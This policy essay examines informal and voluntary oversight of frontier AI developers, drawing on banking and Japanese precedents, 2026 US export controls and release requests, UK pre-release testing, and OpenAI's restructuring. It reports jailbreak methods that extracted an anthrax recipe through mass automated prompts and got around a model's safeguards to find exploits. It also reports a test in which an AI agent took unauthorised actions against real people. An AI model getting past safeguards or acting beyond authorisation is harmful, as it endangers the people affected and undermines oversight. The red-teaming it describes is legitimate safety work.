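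The 1979 act still left much to convention. Licensed institutions had to send the Bank regular reports, but Parliament assumed that the more established "recognised" banks would do so voluntarily. Johnson Matthey Bankers, a recognised bank, failed in 1984, and the Bank took it over, mainly to protect the London gold market. The Banking Act 1987 abolished the distinction between licensed and recognised institutions and gave the Bank greater powers to get information from banks and their auditors.

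Blunden insisted that these laws were not the only source of the Bank's informal authority. He said officials usually asked for changes without mentioning their legal powers, and regular meetings with managers revealed information that inspecting the books would not. He was defending the Bank after some critics had recently wanted to take away its supervisory role, and the history only partly supports him. Informal authority worked best on firms that needed the Bank's favour or expected a law. Blunden himself worried that foreign firms were not used to this kind of relationship and perhaps thought more about their rights than their duties.

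### Administrative guidance in Japan

Japanese ministries used a similar method, called administrative guidance, in which officials advise a firm to do something that the law does not require. Chalmers Johnson describes an example in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). In 1965 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry asked steelmakers to cut production. Sumitomo Metal refused because it thought its quota was unfair. Sumitomo gave in after the ministry, which controlled import permits, threatened to limit the company's coking coal imports to what it needed to make its quota of steel.

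Such threats lost much of their force as Japan removed its controls on trade. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 also bars officials from treating a firm unfavourably because it refused guidance. Officials must tell the firm the purpose and content of the guidance and who is responsible for it, and must generally put this in writing if the firm asks. They can still make requests, but a firm can find out what they want and prove later that they asked.

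### Which conditions hold for AI developers

A frontier developer depends on some parts of government much more than others. A national government can restrict exports, award large contracts and decide who works on classified projects. The UK's AI Security Institute has little to withhold except its help with testing. A developer would give much more weight to a request from the national government than to the same request from the institute, even if the institute understood the technology better.

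Officials and developers also deal with each other repeatedly, as the Bank and the London banks did. But the Bank's officials traded in the financial markets every day, and Blunden listed skill and expertise among the foundations of informal authority. Developers have less reason to respect the judgement of officials who can't check their claims. They may still obey out of fear, but are then less likely to volunteer information.

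Blunden thought informal authority depended just as much on banks' willingness to put a wider interest before their own. AI developers accept some need for government checks, but they compete intensely, and their chief executives can complain directly to ministers or the president, much as Sandberg's bank went over the regulator's head in New York. A junior official's request may be dropped after such a complaint. In 2026 the US government also lacked the backing of a promised law, which the Bank had from 1975, though it had some drastic powers that Congress had created for other purposes.

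### The American requests and orders of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and shared it only with selected partners. The White House responded by drafting an order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Tech Policy Press, a May draft would have let developers give the government access to a new model up to 90 days before other partners received it. The order President Trump signed on 2 June reduced the limit to 30 days.

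Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", give officials early access to it, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who would receive it next. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, would use a classified testing process to decide which models were covered. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

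That disclaimer applied to only one section of the order, and another clause left agencies' existing legal powers intact. The order also created no rights that anyone could enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue simply because the framework had turned out not to be voluntary. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, and that the order sets no limit on how long everyone else might then have to wait.

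On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of organisations for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not give specific details of the security concern. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In practice, a formal restriction on who could use the models had removed them from the market.

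The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all could produce the same demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that the capability was not unique to Fable 5. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders have detailed evidence from only one side.

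Officials seem to have tried informal pressure first. The Atlantic Council reports that an anonymous White House official described the export controls to Politico as a "last resort" after officials had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. If that is accurate, the order was partly a penalty for refusing a request. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped the company would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible.

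The two sides settled within three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also publicly promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside their testers, and computing power for tests.

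While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that 20 partners would get access and that the government was approving it "customer by customer".

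OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. It called this the strongest path to wider availability within weeks in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to an Axios report that Adam Conner cites in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

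Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August. The companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported, but the administration decided not to publish it. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covered only closed models, which the public cannot download, and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", the two tests for whether a model was covered. The administration still had not released it as of mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

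| Date (2026) | Government action | Legal form | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on AI and cybersecurity | Instructions to agencies; voluntary for developers | Full text of the order, but not the classified testing process |
| 12 June | Foreign nationals barred from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding export control order | Anthropic's account; no specific threat disclosed |
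| 26 June | Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | Request | OpenAI's statement; no criteria for choosing partners |
| 30 June | Controls on Anthropic lifted | Binding order withdrawn after private talks | Some of the terms; no guidance for other developers |
| Early August | Framework for reviewing models | Voluntary agreement | Press reports only |

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it, and every other developer could see from the Anthropic order what might happen if they refused. The Center for American Progress leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, takes much the same view. Lutnick's own description also supports it. According to Search Engine Journal's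 *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

There are only two cases, and in the second OpenAI complied, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if it had refused. OpenAI also gave safety reasons of its own for a phased release. But Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open one, so the request probably changed what the company did. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI feared an export ban or wanted to stay on good terms with the White House.

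This arrangement gives developers less security than an ordinary licence, which a company can usually rely on until it breaks the terms. Anthropic worked with the US government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but the Commerce Department still intervened three days after the launch. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that Anthropic's later commitments were a private bargain that left other developers unsure about their own position. Businesses that had built products on the models got no notice and had no say.

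### The case for speed and flexibility

Officials sometimes need to act faster than a legislature can. The Bank of England set up voluntary supervision within months of the secondary banking crisis, but Parliament didn't pass a law until 1979. Even critics of the American approach accept part of this argument. Conner thinks the executive may need to restrict a dangerous model, and Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statutory process.

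The legal scholar Tim Wu made a more general case for informal pressure in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argued that when an industry is changing quickly, an agency that writes binding rules may get them wrong and be stuck with them for years, while an agency that does nothing may let harmful practices take hold. A warning is easier to revise or drop, and the agency can turn it into a formal rule later, after it has seen how firms respond and understands the industry better. Jerry Brito, another legal scholar, objected in 2014 that threats let agencies avoid the public procedures and court review that normally restrain them.

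Frontier AI has the uncertainty that Wu describes. One possible answer to Brito is that a firm can ignore an unjustified threat and make the agency defend its position formally. That worked for the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank, at least until the competition authority reported. It helps an AI developer much less if the agency's next step is an order that takes effect within hours. Informality is also easier to justify when it is a temporary measure, as it was in London after 1974, than when the government says it does not intend to license models.

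Acting quickly also requires someone to judge whether a danger is real. A technically weak agency has to rely on whoever reports the danger. In June 2026 that was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models but also develops its own. If Anthropic's tests were right, the government withdrew a product used around the world over an ability that several available models already had. Officials could have asked for the comparison with other models before acting, which would have required little expertise but perhaps a day or two.

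Officials can act quickly without much secrecy. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle, but wants published thresholds and time limits. She notes that American export rules have for decades included public technical thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. Companies could therefore work out their obligations in advance. Good thresholds are harder to set for AI because a model's ability to attack computer systems can't be reduced to a single number, but even a rough threshold would give developers some warning.

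### Arbitrary pressure and hidden concessions

The administration was already in dispute with Anthropic when it imposed the export controls. In March 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually applies to foreign adversaries, and the two were in litigation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the resulting system of control arbitrary. OpenAI, which had signed a Pentagon contract for classified work, received a request rather than an order.

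The different treatment could also have an innocent explanation. Fable 5 was already in public use when officials learned of the bypass, whereas OpenAI had not yet launched its model and agreed to wait. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was based on security or politics, and officials who acted for good reasons cannot prove it.

Conner worries about less visible abuses. An administration could give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. It could also withhold approval until a developer changes what its model tells users about politics. He doesn't claim that either has happened, but the public might never find out if one did.

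Secret dealings can also conceal favours to firms. The framework reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Nvidia staff took part in the meetings on the framework. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who supports open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. The exclusion may have a practical reason, since officials cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. But that could also be a reason for officials to examine such a model before its release. Nobody outside the meetings can tell how much these technical arguments influenced the decision.

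The largest developers may prefer this kind of oversight. Just Security argues that companies confident of their access to the White House can gain more by influencing officials' discretion than from a comprehensive law. They help design the framework and may become trusted partners, while smaller competitors do not know how to qualify. Outsiders find it hard to see what officials have given away, as with the cooperative workplace safety agencies that Scholz studied.

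Borrowing from Japan's law would be an easy improvement that requires no technical expertise. Officials could put every request to a developer in writing, with their reasons and the name of the person responsible. If the matter was urgent, they could do this within a few days of making the request. The agency could later publish how many requests it had made and how many developers had complied, and release the texts once they were no longer sensitive.

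### What American courts allow

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech is the main limit on informal government pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it found objectionable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or punish anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the listed books, and he stopped selling them. The Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor was legally free to ignore the notices.

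The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that the group could pursue its claim, because officials may criticise and persuade but may not use threats against a third party to punish or suppress speech they dislike. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's wording and tone, the official's regulatory power, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned adverse consequences.

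The request to OpenAI would be hard to classify by these standards. Under *Bantam Books*, a request can be coercive even if the officials making it have no formal power to enforce it. The two White House offices had no power to block GPT-5.6, but the Commerce Department had used such a power against a competitor two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had reason to expect consequences even if nobody mentioned them. But the government has not published the request, and OpenAI described its participation as voluntary.

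It is also uncertain how far these rulings apply to AI. Both concerned officials who wanted to suppress particular views. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. A demand that a developer remove political opinions from a model's answers would probably raise the First Amendment issue much more directly than a request to delay a release because the model is good at hacking.

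A developer whose complaint has nothing to do with speech has weaker protection. It can usually challenge an agency under the federal Administrative Procedure Act only after a final decision, and a request rarely counts as one. Congress has also exempted decisions under the main export control statute from review under that Act, although a company can still bring constitutional claims.

A firm that gives in to official pressure seldom sues. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued rather than the distributor who had stopped selling their books, and in *Vullo*, the gun group sued rather than the insurers. Customers or smaller companies that lost access to an AI model might also sue, but they would have to show that the government caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed claims that officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts, because the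 plaintiffs had not adequately linked the companies' decisions to that pressure. Even plaintiffs who prove their case may not receive compensation. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the gun group's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

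## Pre-release testing by voluntary agreement

The American requests and orders of June 2026 affected who could use certain models and when, but officials learned nothing new from them about what those models could do. To learn what a model can do, the British and American governments rely mainly on agreements in which developers let official testers try it before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-known tester. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through such tests and says that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

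### What an agreement gives the testers

The American centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The companies would give it access to major new models before and after release and work with it on research into the models' risks. The centre would suggest safety improvements. The announcement did not specify how long testers would have or commit the companies to following the suggestions. The centre also has agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the description of them from its website without explanation, Transformer reported. The UK institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

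Testers need more access than ordinary customers get, because when a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, they have to find out whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards stopped it. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, explains that its staff therefore test models with some safety filters switched off and with access to the open internet. In other tests, they leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times feature from May 2026, describes four testers asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it declined, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a step-by-step recipe.

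Such tests carry risks. In July 2026 the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and published an account a week later. Before handing over a model, a developer or its government could reasonably ask how safely the tester will handle it.

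The time available matters more as safeguards improve. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Suppose the average had gone from 10 to 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, and that a team was equally likely to succeed in any hour. A team with a 40-hour week would almost certainly find the jailbreak. After another 40-fold improvement the average would be about 267 hours, and the team's chance of finding it in a week would fall to about 14%. If the team failed, the developer could truthfully report that government testers had found no universal jailbreak, even though one existed.

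The testers share their findings with the developer, which may summarise them in its system card. The UK institute also publishes research and works with Britain's national security agencies. But its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, a Bloomberg Opinion column. So readers of a system card cannot easily find out what the testers wanted to add.

These arrangements don't oblige developers to fix what the testers find. As of December 2025, someone could still get past the safeguards of every system the UK institute had tested, and the public was already using many of those systems. The institute can take an unfixed problem to ministers or the security agencies. It could also publish the details, but that would help attackers, and the institute might lose access to the developer's next model.

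### What the testing has changed

Xander Davies leads the institute's team that attacks models' safeguards. He told the New York Times that his team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. After such findings, he said, companies "try to fix it, report something back to us", and strengthen their systems with the institute's help. His account is good evidence that developers respond, but because he was describing the usual practice, it is weaker evidence that OpenAI fixed this particular weakness.

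OpenAI gave a more precise account of an earlier case in September 2025, when it reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web for a user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The company lost little by fixing them, and neither case shows what a developer would do if the testers' findings called for a delay of several months.

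Developers' system cards suggest that by mid-2026 the British testers were more productive than the American ones. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed multiple vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American centre. The centre may have reported flaws that the companies left out or that officials classified. But the UK institute had far more staff, and the cards show that the developers at least read its findings.

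Testing can also help people other than the developer. When Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States given access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as calling the model the most capable at cyberattacks that the institute had evaluated. It was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. Narayan said the government had acted on the findings but did not say how. The Bank of England, the Treasury and other authorities were reportedly about to meet to discuss the danger to banks.

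An agency with no power over a developer can still warn organisations that might be attacked. This is probably the most dependable benefit of voluntary access because the developer doesn't have to change anything, though it does have to hand over the model early enough for the warning to be useful.

### The model the institute did not get

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, and the UK institute was not among them. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made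 clear at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

De Zoete also told the committee that the institute could still test other leading models early, and that these had included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He credited this to the institute's "trusted relationships", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Because the institute does get models this way, he could not tell Parliament that it had a right to see the one it had missed.

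On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The report therefore has more support than a single anonymous tip, but neither government has published the request.

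| Date (2026) | Event | Who confirmed or reported it | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without UK testing | Anthropic and the institute, on the record | The reason |
| Early September | The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release | The Cabinet Office and de Zoete, on the record | How long the testers had |
| 24 September | Politico reported the White House request | Unnamed American and British officials | The wording, and exactly which models it covered |
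| 12 October | The institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan, on the record | The full list of models, and how long access would last |

The September decision may have been Anthropic's own or, in effect, the US government's. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, says that some British officials suspected the US had requested it but had no confirmation. Anthropic declined to comment. The previous week, it had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible, which suggests that the government had at least some say.

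The treatment of GPT-6 Astra offers some evidence about why British testers did not get Mythos 5.1, but it does not settle the question. A senior American official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". Yet the British testers had Astra before its release, at about the time they did not get Mythos. American officials may test each model first and then let the British test it, and may have finished with Astra but not with Mythos. The restriction may also have been specific to Mythos, since the previous version remained limited to approved American organisations after the export controls ended.

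*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) went further than the evidence in reporting that the institute would not get to test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources had described a request to wait for an American review rather than a permanent refusal. But the companies had already launched those models on 22 September, and if the British testers had to wait until after a launch, they would lose the chance to get a flaw fixed before the public could exploit it.

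Access improved, and Narayan announced on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. Such access had previously been routine, but he said the government had spent the preceding weeks working with Washington and the developers to "retain access", including at a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland. Asked how lasting the arrangement was, he replied that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

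The need to keep access may also affect what Britain is willing to say about AI. In September more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, supported a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, but the UK had not signed. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* quotes the former cabinet minister Darren Jones as saying that the institute's special access to American models was partly why the government would want to stay aligned with the United States. Jones wanted the UK to sign anyway. If he was right about the motive, relying on voluntary access constrained UK policy in a way that doesn't appear in any testing agreement.

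### Washington's own testers

The American centre is in the same country as the developers, and its government can evidently get models early, but the centre has lost much of its independence and public voice. The White House removed its director, Collin Burns, in April. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, has since resigned, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director, according to the Associated Press.

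Fall was still in charge during the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Officials apparently had the centre's test results, but no law required them to use them or to explain why they had not.

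In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, so outsiders now find it harder to judge whether decisions follow its findings. Members of Congress began asking in August why the administration had done this. In September President Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

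In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

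The second view has some merit, since the centre's distance from the White House did not give it much influence in June. But a tester that reports privately to the president's staff is useful to the public only if those staff want to hear bad news. Publishing the results would be a partial safeguard, because if the centre found a serious flaw and the White House allowed the release anyway, the public could at least see the disagreement.

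### Expertise without authority

The UK institute does not meet Bovens' test of accountability because it has no means of imposing consequences. It can observe the models it receives, though it sees much less of how a developer uses models internally. It can also ask for explanations, and its staff would recognise a bad one. The American centre is in the same position, and its own government can keep its findings private.

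The institute does have some influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps protect British networks. In November 2026 the institute wrote to warn the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee and promised to seek an international agreement in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies.

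Burnham's immediate response still relied on persuasion. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. He also asked the institute to publish the letter. A less receptive prime minister could have kept it private, as the American administration has done with the centre's assessments.

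The institute's accountability is also fairly weak. In September Byrne, the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when members were away. Slow scheduling is a minor failing, but a body that asks developers to be open about their risks ought to be available to the legislators who fund it.

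On this evidence, the institute supplies the knowledge needed for oversight, but others have to do the overseeing. The arrangement can hold a developer to account to some extent if ministers or regulators act on the institute's findings. Otherwise, the institute is closer to a well-informed adviser whose advice the developer may ignore.

### Whether to give testers legal powers

British politicians have discussed such powers for years. Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the companies developing the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had not introduced a bill more than a year after taking office. The campaign group ControlAI wrote in 2025 that the government had also promised to make the institute a statutory body, with its existence and functions set out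 in law. Asked that July whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers, a minister, Clark, replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

After the Hugging Face attack in 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In a letter to Byrne's committee later that month, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

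In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused", according to the legal news site Mondaq. It recommended a new AI law, an independent oversight body, and a stronger role for the institute, backed by statute. OpenAI had also recently proposed AI-specific rules for the UK that would give the institute a central role.

OpenAI's support is understandable, because a developer that already submits its models loses little if the law makes its rivals do the same, and it may prefer one respected tester to several regulators. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned that AI companies lobbying for regulation might be "moat digging", or making it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market. This risk is a reason to look closely at which companies a law would cover, but it doesn't make compulsory testing a bad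 idea.

The mildest way to give the institute a statutory footing would be to write its existing tasks into law, which would make it harder for a future government to abolish or silence it. A stronger law would let it demand models and information, and the strongest would let it or another body stop a release. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in Congress, takes the mild approach to the American centre. It would secure the centre's present role and order a study of whether it needs more authority, but developers could still refuse to give it a model.

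The main argument against compulsion is that it might give testers worse access. A developer that trusts the institute can lend it engineers, switch off filters and explain its safeguards, but one that expects the findings to lead to a penalty may provide the model with minimal help and have its lawyers answer questions. In 2024 a Tony Blair Institute report recommended that the UK institute become an independent body focused on science and stay out of regulation, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the report, and their employers had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but academics wrote much of it.

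Whether voluntary testing finds more flaws than compulsory testing depends on how much developers help and which models they withhold. Suppose ten models have 20 serious flaws between them, spread evenly, and testers with the developers' willing help find 60% of the flaws in any model they see. If developers submit nine of the ten, the testers find about 11 flaws. If a law brings in the tenth model but resentful developers help so little that testers find only 40%, they find 8. But if the withheld model is its developer's most powerful and has 10 of the 20 flaws, voluntary testing finds only 6, while compulsory testing still finds 8.

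Mythos 5.1 was that kind of model. Anthropic presented it as its most advanced for cybersecurity and biology, and it had looser safeguards than the models on general sale. British banking also suggests that regulators can have legal powers and still talk frankly with firms. The Bank of England kept its informal meetings with managers after Parliament gave it statutory powers, and the FCA's duty of openness applies to firms that speak to their supervisors regularly. A law could set a minimum, such as access to every frontier model a fixed number of days before its release, and leave the testers and developers to agree on anything more. If a separate body had the power to penalise, as the human rights committee's proposal might allow, the testers would keep some of their good relations with developers, though developers would know that the two bodies talk to each other.

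A British law would still have done little about the September dispute. Parliament can make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. If the White House did ask the company to wait, a British legal demand would have left Anthropic facing conflicting demands from two governments, one of which had shut off its best models in June. Jones suggested that the UK offer to broker an agreement with Washington on mandatory testing. Without such an agreement, the institute's access to the most restricted American models will depend on American permission, whatever powers Parliament gives it.

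## OpenAI's agreement with two state attorneys general

In negotiations in 2024 and 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, obtained 20 commitments from OpenAI, several of them about safety. Their offices do legal work and do not test AI models, but the two officials had leverage because OpenAI wanted to change its corporate structure and could not safely do so while they objected. The British testers, by contrast, understand frontier models but cannot make a developer act on what they find.

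### How charity law reached an AI developer

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and kept control of it. OpenAI promised Microsoft a share of the profits, up to 100 times Microsoft's initial investment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

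Shareholders can sue directors who misuse a company's money, but a charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too scattered to act. American states therefore give their attorneys general the job of protecting charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so California's attorney general had authority over it as well as Delaware's.

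In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new for-profit company run the business while the nonprofit spent money on health care, education and science. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the plan, says this would have left the nonprofit with no more power than a minority shareholder. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their power over the business, because they could influence it only through the nonprofit.

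In a petition posted on the San Francisco Foundation's website, nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked Bonta in April 2025 to ensure that OpenAI's charitable assets went to independent nonprofits. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. But it dropped its original plan that May after discussions with the two attorneys general and nonprofit groups, SHOOTonline reported. Under the new plan, the nonprofit would keep control of a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as shareholders' interests.

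The main issue in reviewing these plans was whether a charity was getting too little for what it gave up. Lawyers and bankers judge such things routinely, and they didn't need to understand neural networks to do so here. Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. The nonprofit ended up with about 26% of the new company, worth $130 billion, compared with a stake of roughly $30 billion reported in January 2025. Much of that increase came from OpenAI's rising value. Not For Private Gain estimates that the earlier stake was 9–19% of the company, which would have been worth about $45 billion to $95 billion by October. The nonprofit also gave up its right to all profits above the old caps, so it is unclear whether it gained overall.

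### Why the leverage came before approval

OpenAI had to change its structure or risk its funding. Investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company, Business Standard reports. More investment was pending, and SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment two months after the attorneys general agreed. Jennings' review took more than a year, and the delay mostly hurt OpenAI. After the restructuring, delay would hurt the states more, because OpenAI could keep operating while a lawsuit went through the courts.

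Suppose an objection would have cost OpenAI $10 billion and the company thought it 20% likely. OpenAI would then have accepted any conditions that cost less than $2 billion. After approval, the officials can no longer stop something the company badly wants, even if they are just as determined. If the worst likely court order would cost $1 billion and the state again has a 20% chance of obtaining it, OpenAI would give up only $200 million to avoid it.

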